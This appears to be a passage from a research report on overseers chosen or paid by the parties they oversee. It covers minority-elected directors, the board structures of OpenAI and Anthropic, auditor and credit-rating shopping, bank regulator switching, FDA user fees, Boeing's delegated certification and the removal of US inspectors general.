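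Italy and Israel give minority shareholders a say in choosing directors. Many listed companies in both countries have a controlling shareholder who could otherwise elect the whole board, and whose dealings with the company need oversight. Since 2005, Italian law has required listed companies to reserve at least one board seat for a candidate from a slate proposed by minority shareholders with no links to the winning slate. Israeli law requires public companies to have at least two outside directors, and since 2011 their election has generally needed a majority of the votes cast by shareholders other than the controlling one.

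The Italian rule lets minority shareholders propose a director, whereas the Israeli rule mainly lets them block the company's candidates. This veto is weaker if the company can keep proposing candidates who are acceptable but unlikely to challenge it. Neither rule gives the minority control of the board. One director out of nine can ask for documents, question a deal and record dissent, but needs four other votes to block a decision.

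The American results indirectly support having directors elected by minority shareholders, because independent directors who joined the board before the executive took office were associated with tougher oversight. But those directors had usually hired the executive, and an average board had about three of them. A lone director elected by minority shareholders might do less, or might do more because other investors expect it.

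### OpenAI and Anthropic

Two AI developers have gone further and given the power to appoint most or all of their directors to bodies meant to serve a public mission. Here the principal includes the public as well as shareholders, and the overseen party is each company's management.

OpenAI's board once belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took Altman back. Board members who had focused on safety were then pushed out. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but no successor could have kept the staff. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a chief executive's bargaining power comes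 from being hard to replace, and Altman had enough of it to reverse his dismissal and have his overseers replaced.

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors, and a Foundation committee can veto decisions on safety. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that these powers provide much oversight. According to Gioino's account of his argument, Altman selected the current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on it, so most of the people who appoint the company's directors are company directors themselves. Altman could not choose freely at first, however, because Adam D'Angelo, who had backed his dismissal, kept a seat on the board formed in November 2023.

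Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, separates the two bodies. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors. Their terms last one year, so a trustee who wants to stay needs the support of the other trustees, not of management. But the company has some influence over who the trustees are. It chose the first ones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and serving trustees choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Richard Fontaine joined.

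Trustees can also take jobs at the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for such a job has an incentive to stay on good terms with management, and the rule against financial interests does not remove that incentive. After Stubbs joined in October, the Trust had four members and one vacancy.

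The Trust's control of the board also depends on filling its seats. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority, four of the seven directors, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the four resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. The Trust lacked a majority during those months because it had not appointed a replacement.

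Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public sale of shares, gives the Trust general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. It also creates a single share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. That share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two agreements filed with the statement let Dario Amodei vote shares held by charities.

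Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule on independent nominating committees. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This gives management back the formal role in nominations that the 2002 rules took away at other companies. The Trust still elects its own directors, and two of them, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's committee on safety and risk.

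People disagree most about who can overrule the Trust. The 2023 arrangement let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. Fried considers such a power healthy because trustees who can lose their positions will not push investors too far. For that reason, Fried considers Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post published before the trust agreement was, warned that such terms could leave the Trust without practical power even if nobody intended that.

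The answer matters more if those shareholders work for the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. On that reading, the people the Trust oversees could overturn its decisions by vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign. The founders' special share disappears once most of them have left, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. KSL reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats come up for election each year.

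## Firms that hire and pay their auditors and credit raters

An outside accounting firm audits a listed company's annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Companies that issue bonds hire and pay credit raters in much the same way.

### How a company hires its auditor

At a large American company, the chief financial officer usually organises the search for an auditor and invites accounting firms to bid. The audit committee, a group of independent directors, chooses the firm and agrees the fee. The committee and the firm sign a letter setting out the work, and most companies then ask shareholders to ratify the appointment, although the vote doesn't bind the board. Managers often chose the auditor until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the committee direct responsibility for appointing,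 paying and overseeing it.

The committee can also dismiss the auditor. The company must then promptly tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and disclose any disagreements with the auditor and any unfavourable opinions from the previous two years. Lennox (2002) notes in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* that British companies had no such duty to notify the London Stock Exchange. Audit firms may sell their clients tax advice and some other services if the committee approves. Managers no longer control the auditor's appointment, but they keep some influence over it because they work with the auditors throughout the year and can complain about them to the committee.

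Managers of a struggling company want to avoid a going-concern opinion more than any other audit verdict. It is a warning of substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, and it can push down the share price and make lenders withdraw.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron from its formation in 1985 until its collapse in 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that fees from the company might reach $100 million a year, and kept it as a client. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Soon after the partners' discussion, following complaints from Enron, Andersen removed him from work on the company.

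These events are consistent with an overseer that fears losing a client and a client that can get a difficult individual removed. They are not an example of opinion shopping, because Enron never changed auditors. They also do not show that consulting fees caused the failure. The audit fee alone was worth protecting, and Enron's total fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, though they mattered far more to the Houston office that ran the audit. Enron also had an audit committee of outside directors, chaired by a former dean of Stanford's business school. Andersen was convicted in 2002 of obstructing justice by shredding documents, not of conducting a lenient audit. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

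### Measuring opinion shopping

A company can gain by switching auditors even if its next opinion is no better than its last, because the relevant comparison is with the opinion its old auditor would have given that year. Early American studies instead compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first, found no general improvement, and concluded that shopping for opinions was futile. Suppose a company's finances are getting worse, and its present auditor has a 60% chance of issuing a warning this year while another firm has a 40% chance. Switching cuts the company's risk of a warning by a third, even though the new opinion may well be worse than last year's.

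*Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) introduced a better test using British data. The test uses companies that kept their auditors and companies that changed them to estimate each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion from its present auditor and from a new one. British companies tended to switch when the chance was lower with a new auditor, so they were probably shopping for opinions. The 2002 paper applied the test to 19,273 company-years of American data from 1996 to 1998 and found the same pattern. Lennox estimated that shopping motivated 17% of the 828 dismissals in the sample, or about 140. These dismissals came later in the year than others, perhaps because companies waited to see what opinion their auditor was going to give. The estimates depend on the accuracy of the model's predictions, and a company that switched because of something the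 model omits could be wrongly counted as shopping.

Choi and three colleagues used a similar approach on about 3,560 American companies that were losing money or burning cash. They classed 57% as opinion shoppers, according to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). Only 16% of the shoppers received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others. Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions beforehand, compared with 19% of the rest.

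The 57% counts a company as a shopper if the model predicts that its auditor was the more lenient choice, even if it kept that auditor out of habit. The bankruptcy figures are more informative because those companies really were in danger, though the group is small. Financial misstatements were more common only among shoppers that changed auditors. Choi and colleagues suggest that a new auditor is easier to pressure because it needs to keep the client long enough to recover its start-up costs. Shoppers that switched tended to go to smaller firms, which had weaker reputations and less money to lose in a lawsuit.

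Companies can also shop for audit opinions without changing firms. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, found that American companies avoided going-concern opinions by moving to another office of the same audit firm. This doesn't trigger the disclosure that a change of firm does, and Hou told the Smith School of Business, in *Shopping for a pretty picture or an accurate one*, that a company can do it "under the radar". Whether companies can shop between individual partners seems to vary by country. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies shopped successfully between audit firms but not between partners, whereas earlier research in China had found shopping between partners.

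### Audit committees, service bans and rotation

One remedy for opinion shopping is to have the audit committee, rather than managers, decide whether to dismiss the auditor. Lennox's American data, from before the 2002 Act, when committees had less power, suggest that many committees tried to do their job. They were more likely to disapprove of a dismissal when shopping appeared to motivate it. But independent members then left those committees at a higher rate, either in protest or because managers got rid of them. *Opinion Shopping and the Role of Audit Committees*, a commentary on the study, adds that companies often dismissed the auditor anyway. Company filings record only approval, so Lennox had to infer disapproval partly from how often committees met.

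After the 2002 Act, managers could no longer formally overrule the audit committee. In Choi and colleagues' data, opinion shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, then returned to its earlier level. Andersen's collapse may have made auditors cautious for a few years, and the committee rule may have added little. As with nominating committees, many audit committee members joined the board under the chief executive whose accounts they oversee.

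The Act also stopped auditors from selling bookkeeping, valuation, financial system design and several other services to companies they audit. An auditor therefore loses less revenue when a client leaves, but it still loses the audit fee. The Act also affected the pool of future auditors. After it passed, accountants were less likely to move into consulting or to jobs with their clients, their wages fell, and the students who chose accounting degrees were weaker.

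Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client. American law makes the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years but lets the firm stay indefinitely. The US audit regulator considered mandatory rotation of firms in 2011, but dropped the idea after the House of Representatives voted against it in 2013. The European Union adopted mandatory firm rotation, generally with a ten-year limit that member states can extend.

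Under compulsory rotation, an auditor who wants to keep a client has less to lose by being honest, because the engagement will end on a known date anyway. But the company still chooses the successor, so each rotation gives it another chance to look for a lenient auditor. Rotation also means that more companies have new auditors, who know less about them and who, according to Choi and colleagues, are easier to pressure. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, warned that compulsory rotation could make audit reports less accurate. European law deals with part of the problem by forbidding companies to dismiss an auditor over a disagreement about accounting.

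### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA downwards. American agencies at first sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, an arrangement called *issuer-pays*, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For four years, the two largest agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

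Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's. S&P's ratings were lower while investors paid it, but the difference disappeared in 1974, when S&P began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. Because the comparison uses ratings of the same bonds, the change can't be explained by S&P having better bonds to rate after 1974. The comparison can't show whether S&P's ratings were more accurate before or after the change, since they might have been too harsh before. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. A general correction of excessive harshness would not obviously produce that pattern.

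Issuers can also shop for ratings, as in the models described earlier. According to *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, an agency that loses the job rarely publishes a detailed report on the deal, which makes the shopping hard for investors to see.

These problems were worst in structured products, which banks create by pooling loans such as mortgages and selling slices of the income. Owners of the top slice are paid first, so it can earn an AAA rating even if many of the loans are risky. A few large banks supplied much of the rating business, and a bank could adjust the slices until an agency agreed to the rating it wanted. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, testified in 2010 that the threat of losing business, even if never carried out, "absolutely tilted the balance" away from independent judgment. Issuers that were large or brought an agency more of this work received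 better ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006.

The downgrades alone don't prove that payment corrupted the ratings. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, and many investors who had no such conflict made the same mistake. The link between how much business an issuer gave an agency and the ratings it received is better evidence of corruption, because a shared modelling error would not give the best customers higher ratings.

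In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a board under the SEC, rather than the issuer, choose which agency gave a structured product its first rating. Negotiators from the House and Senate replaced this in the final Dodd-Frank Act with an order for the SEC to study the idea and then, where appropriate, adopt it or something better. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place the following year, but the SEC never made a rule. Opponents argued that investors would treat an assigned rating as having government approval, that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that a board would struggle to measure which agencies were accurate. Congress was also trying to make investors and regulators rely less on ratings, which was hard to reconcile with having a public body assign them.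 Nobody tested the proposal, so its rejection is little evidence of whether it would have worked.

Some conflicts would remain if investors paid for ratings again, because investors who own a bond benefit from a high rating and those who have bet against it benefit from a low one. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

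### When audit firms chose their own reviewers

From the late 1980s until the early 2000s, American audit firms with listed clients had to have other accountants review their quality controls every three years. A firm could ask its professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), to assemble a review team, go to an association of accounting firms, or pick another audit firm itself. In *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) studied 1,001 reviews issued between 1997 and 2003. In 914 of them, one audit firm had reviewed another. The AICPA barred pairs of firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had done so.

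Only 41 of the reviews, about 4%, reported serious weaknesses, although about half reported lesser ones. Clients could still learn from the results. Firms gained 3.5% more clients on average in the year after a clean review, and lost 6.8% after one that reported serious weaknesses. Firms with clean reviews were also less likely to have clients whose accounts had led to SEC enforcement action.

A good review was worth money, so firms had a reason to look for a lenient reviewer. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a bad review. In Hilary and Lennox's data, teams assembled by the AICPA were tougher than other reviewers, but they did only 14 of the reviews. Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, had a better comparison because the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB),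 created by the 2002 Act, later inspected the same firms. Firms that had chosen their own reviewers, especially reviewers they probably already knew, tended to have peer reviews that were more favourable than their later PCAOB reports.

Reviewers who knew the firm's industry were less likely to give such favourable reviews, and reviewers from the same area tended to be harsher than the PCAOB. Hilary and Lennox also found that nearby reviewers were tougher, but attributed this to competition for clients. Anantharaman's additional tests suggest that local reviewers knew more about the firm. Both explanations could be true, but if expertise is the reason, a rule that keeps rivals from reviewing each other would remove some of the best-informed reviewers.

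Firms could also influence a review after choosing the reviewer. In a survey described in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), almost half the firms said they had worked on the selected audit files before handing them over, and a fifth had been able to choose which audits the reviewer examined. The peer review system lost its remaining credibility in December 2001, when Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review shortly before Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents.

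### Inspection by the PCAOB

The PCAOB chooses its own inspectors, who cannot be current employees of audit firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. Listed companies provide most of its funding through a fee proportional to their market value, so no audit firm pays for its own inspection. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

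Inspecting auditors seems to have made company accounts more credible. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings announcements once the new inspection system applied to it. Companies came under the system at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, which helps to separate its effect from that of the other reforms.

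PCAOB reports have been less useful than the earlier peer reviews for choosing an auditor. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB reports and found no link between the weaknesses listed in them and whether the audit firms later gained or lost clients. The reports give no overall grade, and by law criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Peer reviewers had published both an overall grade and their criticisms of quality controls. The reform replaced overseers whom the firms could choose with independent ones who told the public less, but it could have made oversight independent without reducing what was published.

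Inspectors examine only a sample of audits, so advance knowledge of the sample is valuable. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* that partners could predict which of their audits their own firm would inspect, and that teams concentrated their effort on those. KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned PCAOB inspections through people it had hired from the regulator, and paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019.

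Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB in 2025. A House bill would have transferred its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that the provision did not belong in a budget bill. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the SEC chairman's request. Her successor, Jim Logothetis, had spent most of his career at EY, one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects.

Under Logothetis, the board opened a new channel in June for audit firms to consult it and get faster, more consistent guidance (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*). Two months later it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. Together, the changes give the overseen firms easier access to the board and would leave investors, the principal, without a dedicated office. But the board has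 also invited public comments on its agenda for the first time, and in November it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). A stricter standard for firms' quality controls takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than planned. It is too early to tell whether inspections have become more lenient.

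### The defence of client payment

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a low price and for people who understand its business. Companies on the whole moved towards audit firms with good peer reviews, which supports this argument. Lennox's estimate also implies that more than 80% of dismissals were unrelated to opinion shopping. Even a switch that looks like shopping may be an attempt to get a more accurate opinion, a possibility that Chen and colleagues allow for when a company moves between offices. But companies in trouble have the strongest reason to shop, and their accounts are the ones investors most need checked. Similarly, S&P's ratings became more generous only where its conflict of interest was greater.

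The evidence suggests that concern for reputation only weakly restrains rating agencies, though defenders of issuer-pays also argue that no single fee is worth an agency's reputation. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than their finances would predict, but did not default less often. Investors partly recognized this and paid less for those companies' bonds. The issuer bore that cost, while the agency kept its client. *Do rating agencies benefit* found that Moody's and Fitch both gained fees and market share when they moved American municipal bonds to a new scale that raised many ratings. Andersen lost its reputation and its business, but only after its client had gone bankrupt and Andersen had faced criminal charges.

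Liability constrains some firms more than others. The University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research linking critical PCAOB reports to lawsuits against smaller audit firms but not necessarily against the largest. Such a report makes smaller firms easier to sue successfully because less is otherwise known about them, but they also have less money to pay damages, and companies that shop for auditors tend to choose them. Rating agencies long argued in court that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its ratings before the financial crisis, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017, about a decade after they had earned the fees.

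## Regulated parties that choose, fund or remove their regulators

The law normally determines which government regulator oversees a firm, so the firm can't choose one as it might choose an auditor. But American banks can pick their supervisor, and other regulated parties have other ways to influence theirs. Drug companies pay for the review of their own drugs, and Boeing employees do certification work for the aviation regulator. Presidents dismiss officials who investigate their administrations, and AI companies and their investors help to elect the legislators who will regulate them.

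### Banks that change supervisor

A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Until 2011 a lender could also become a savings institution, or thrift, under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). A healthy bank can change charter without its present regulator's consent. The OCC gets almost all its funding from fees on the banks it supervises, and the OTS depended on such fees too, so both lost income when a bank moved to another regulator.

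Countrywide Financial, a giant mortgage lender, announced in November 2006 that it would give up its national charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter, under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The company cited future growth, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006), which noted that some people considered the OTS more tolerant. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found other motives, summarised in *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had begun to examine property appraisals more closely, and the Federal Reserve disliked a type of mortgage that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. According to *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008), the OTS promised Countrywide more flexible oversight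 of its mortgage lending.

Countrywide switched regulators in spring 2007 and was in serious trouble by August. It had already made most of its bad loans by then, so the switch can't explain much of its collapse. The failure of Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift, is better evidence against the OTS. Congressional investigators largely blamed delayed action, which they traced to inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. But a regulator can fail without competing for fees. McCoy (2009) told the Senate of failures at the OTS, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Reserve charges the banks it supervises no such fees. Congress abolished the OTS in 2010 and made switching harder.

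Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, tested whether switching charters gets banks better ratings, using examinations of small and mid-sized banks from 1993 to 2012. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (no concerns) to 5 (in need of immediate attention), and a rating of 3 or worse brings more inspections and often higher fees. Among banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charters got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two thirds of the national banks and half of the state banks that switched.

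Banks that switched regulators may already have been healthier, since regulators are supposed to turn away troubled applicants. To account for this, Rezende used the fees that regulators charge. These vary with a bank's size, sometimes in sudden steps, so they gave some banks a reason to switch that was unrelated to their condition. Switching still raised ratings, and by this estimate it made a rating of 1 or 2 almost certain. The exact size of the effect is doubtful, partly because Rezende had to apply the states' 2013 fee schedules to earlier years. But banks that switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating, which suggests that their new ratings were too generous.

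Ratings improved whether banks switched from state to national regulators or the other way, so neither group can have been more lenient with every bank. Regulators may have gone easy on newcomers to attract them. Or they may have honestly disagreed about particular banks, and each bank moved to the regulator with the higher opinion of it, much as drug companies found cardiologists who already favoured their methods.

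Switching regulators also gave some banks more time before a downgrade. Silverton Bank moved to the OCC in 2007 and kept its rating of 2, although OCC examiners had found significant weaknesses before the agency accepted the bank. The OCC did not fully examine Silverton until June 2008, 17 months after its previous full examination, and then lowered the rating to 5. Colonial Bank changed regulators in 1997, 2003 and 2008, the last time while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it. Both banks failed in 2009.

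### Two examiners taking turns

How much a bank can gain by choosing its examiner depends on how much examiners differ. Agarwal and colleagues measured this difference using a schedule that banks do not choose. A 1994 law intended to reduce paperwork led state and federal examiners to take turns examining many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. A bank's condition does not affect whose turn it is, so if one group consistently gives the same banks worse ratings, the difference must come from the examiners or from how banks behave under them.

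Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. For downgrades to 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, often partly reversing federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits when federal examiners had their turn, but their lending did not grow more slowly. The schedule covered only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, so the study can't show how far examiners differ over banks already in trouble.

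States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and failed banks there cost more to wind up. Individual banks with a larger gap between their state and federal assessments were also more likely to fail later. The gap alone could mean that federal examiners were too harsh, but these failures suggest that state examiners were too lenient.

State regulators objected to the study. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2012) sent a formal reply to the first version, and state officials complained in American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the agencies the study portrayed favorably. Their affiliation is a fair reason to check the work, but the evidence on bank failures does not depend on any examiner's opinion.

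Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments were short of money and skilled staff. Bribery and hopes of a job at a bank did not explain the leniency. A bank can choose a charter that brings an examiner who already worries about local jobs, so it doesn't have to influence the examiner. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were. They also found that supervision became more lenient when state and federal examiners began taking turns instead of both examining a bank in every period.

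### Fees for reviewing drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company can sell a new drug. Before 1992, taxpayers funded the reviews, the FDA had too few reviewers, and patients often waited more than two years for a decision. In 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies for reviews and use the money to hire staff. In exchange, the FDA accepted target times for its reviews, now usually ten months for an ordinary application and six for an urgent one, often counted from two months after submission. Fees now pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

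The FDA's position differs from the OTS's in two ways. A company pays the fee when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides, and it can't take its application to a rival American regulator. In the earlier calculation about losing a client, the chance that a strict verdict drives the company away is therefore close to zero. Drug companies do have influence as a group, however. The fee programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the targets with the industry. If the FDA could not reach agreement, it would risk losing the money that pays many of its reviewers.

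Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, largely because the FDA had hired hundreds more reviewers. Slow reviews also harm patients, who go without drugs that work. The economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the fee programme had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was 56,000 years. On those figures patients gained even in the worst case, though withdrawn drugs account for only part of the harm that unsafe drugs can do.

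Evidence on safety is less clear. The GAO found little change in the share of drugs that companies withdrew, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the programme to 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Cassie Frank and colleagues followed drugs for longer and reported in 2014 that about 27% of those approved after the Act later left the market or received the FDA's strongest warning, compared with about 21% of those approved before it. The Act may not explain this difference, because the drugs, the FDA's methods of detecting side effects and its readiness to issue warnings had also changed.

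It is more revealing to compare drugs approved under the same system. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that FDA approvals bunched just before the target dates, and that drugs approved in those last weeks had more safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. A 2012 study led by Carpenter again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals and safety warnings. Companies had paid fees for all of these drugs, so the difference suggests a problem with the deadlines rather than a wish to please whoever pays. Congress could keep the fees and relax the deadlines, or move the money through a fund whose terms the industry doesn't help negotiate.

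### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every airliner, and for decades it has delegated part of the work to manufacturers' employees, both for their expertise and to save money. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, who reported to FAA staff. In 2009 Boeing moved to Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company runs a unit that acts for the FAA. Boeing chose the unit's members, and they reported to Boeing managers.

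Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. House of Representatives investigators found that about 1,500 Boeing employees were acting for the FAA, and that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when the MAX was going through certification, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show how often pressure changed a decision, but Boeing conducted it before the crashes gave anyone a reason to shift blame.

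The House investigators also described specific failures by Boeing employees acting for the FAA. Some of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a delay that Boeing judged could be catastrophic. The investigators found no sign that they told the agency. Another agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, after colleagues had warned that calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training.

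An international panel of aviation regulators likewise found signs of undue pressure on the unit's members and thought the FAA had not been involved enough in assessing MCAS. A committee set up by the Department of Transportation, however, considered delegation an effective part of a very safe system. Using only government staff would not have solved every problem. The House investigators found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who set training requirements.

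Since Congress changed the law in December 2020, the FAA must approve each person a manufacturer selects for such a unit and assign advisers to the unit's members. Members can speak to the FAA directly, and company supervisors who interfere with them face penalties. The FAA also can't delegate decisions on certain critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about them, including those about how pilots will react. The manufacturer still picks the candidates and pays them.

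An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. It also found that managers could still punish the unit's members through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA. Comparing those weeks could show whether the two find different numbers of faults, much as the alternating schedule for bank examiners allowed their results to be compared.

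### Dismissing the watchdogs

Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and misconduct inside US government departments, and report to both Congress and the head of the department. The overseen party is the administration, and the principal is the public, represented by Congress. The President can remove inspectors general, but by law must first give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Donald Trump dismissed 17 of them, the number given in the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. The notice was a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities".

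The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* traces the suit that eight of the inspectors general filed in February. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that the President had almost certainly broken the law but refused to reinstate them. The President could give notice and remove them again 30 days later, and Reyes held that losing 30 days of work was not an injury that justified reinstating them. During the case, the President nominated replacements for four of the posts. After a pause to wait for the Supreme Court, in July 2026 Reyes set a timetable for arguments on what else the eight might be owed, such as back pay.

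The case the judge was waiting for concerned much stronger protection against removal. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, served seven-year terms, and a President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that rule in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In March 2025 the President dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, for being out of step with the administration's priorities.

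On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) to strike down the protection and overrule what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the President must be able to remove officials who exercise the President's power, because voters can then hold one person responsible. On this view, an independent agency is still subject to politics and is often more dependent on Congress. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the decision lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will.

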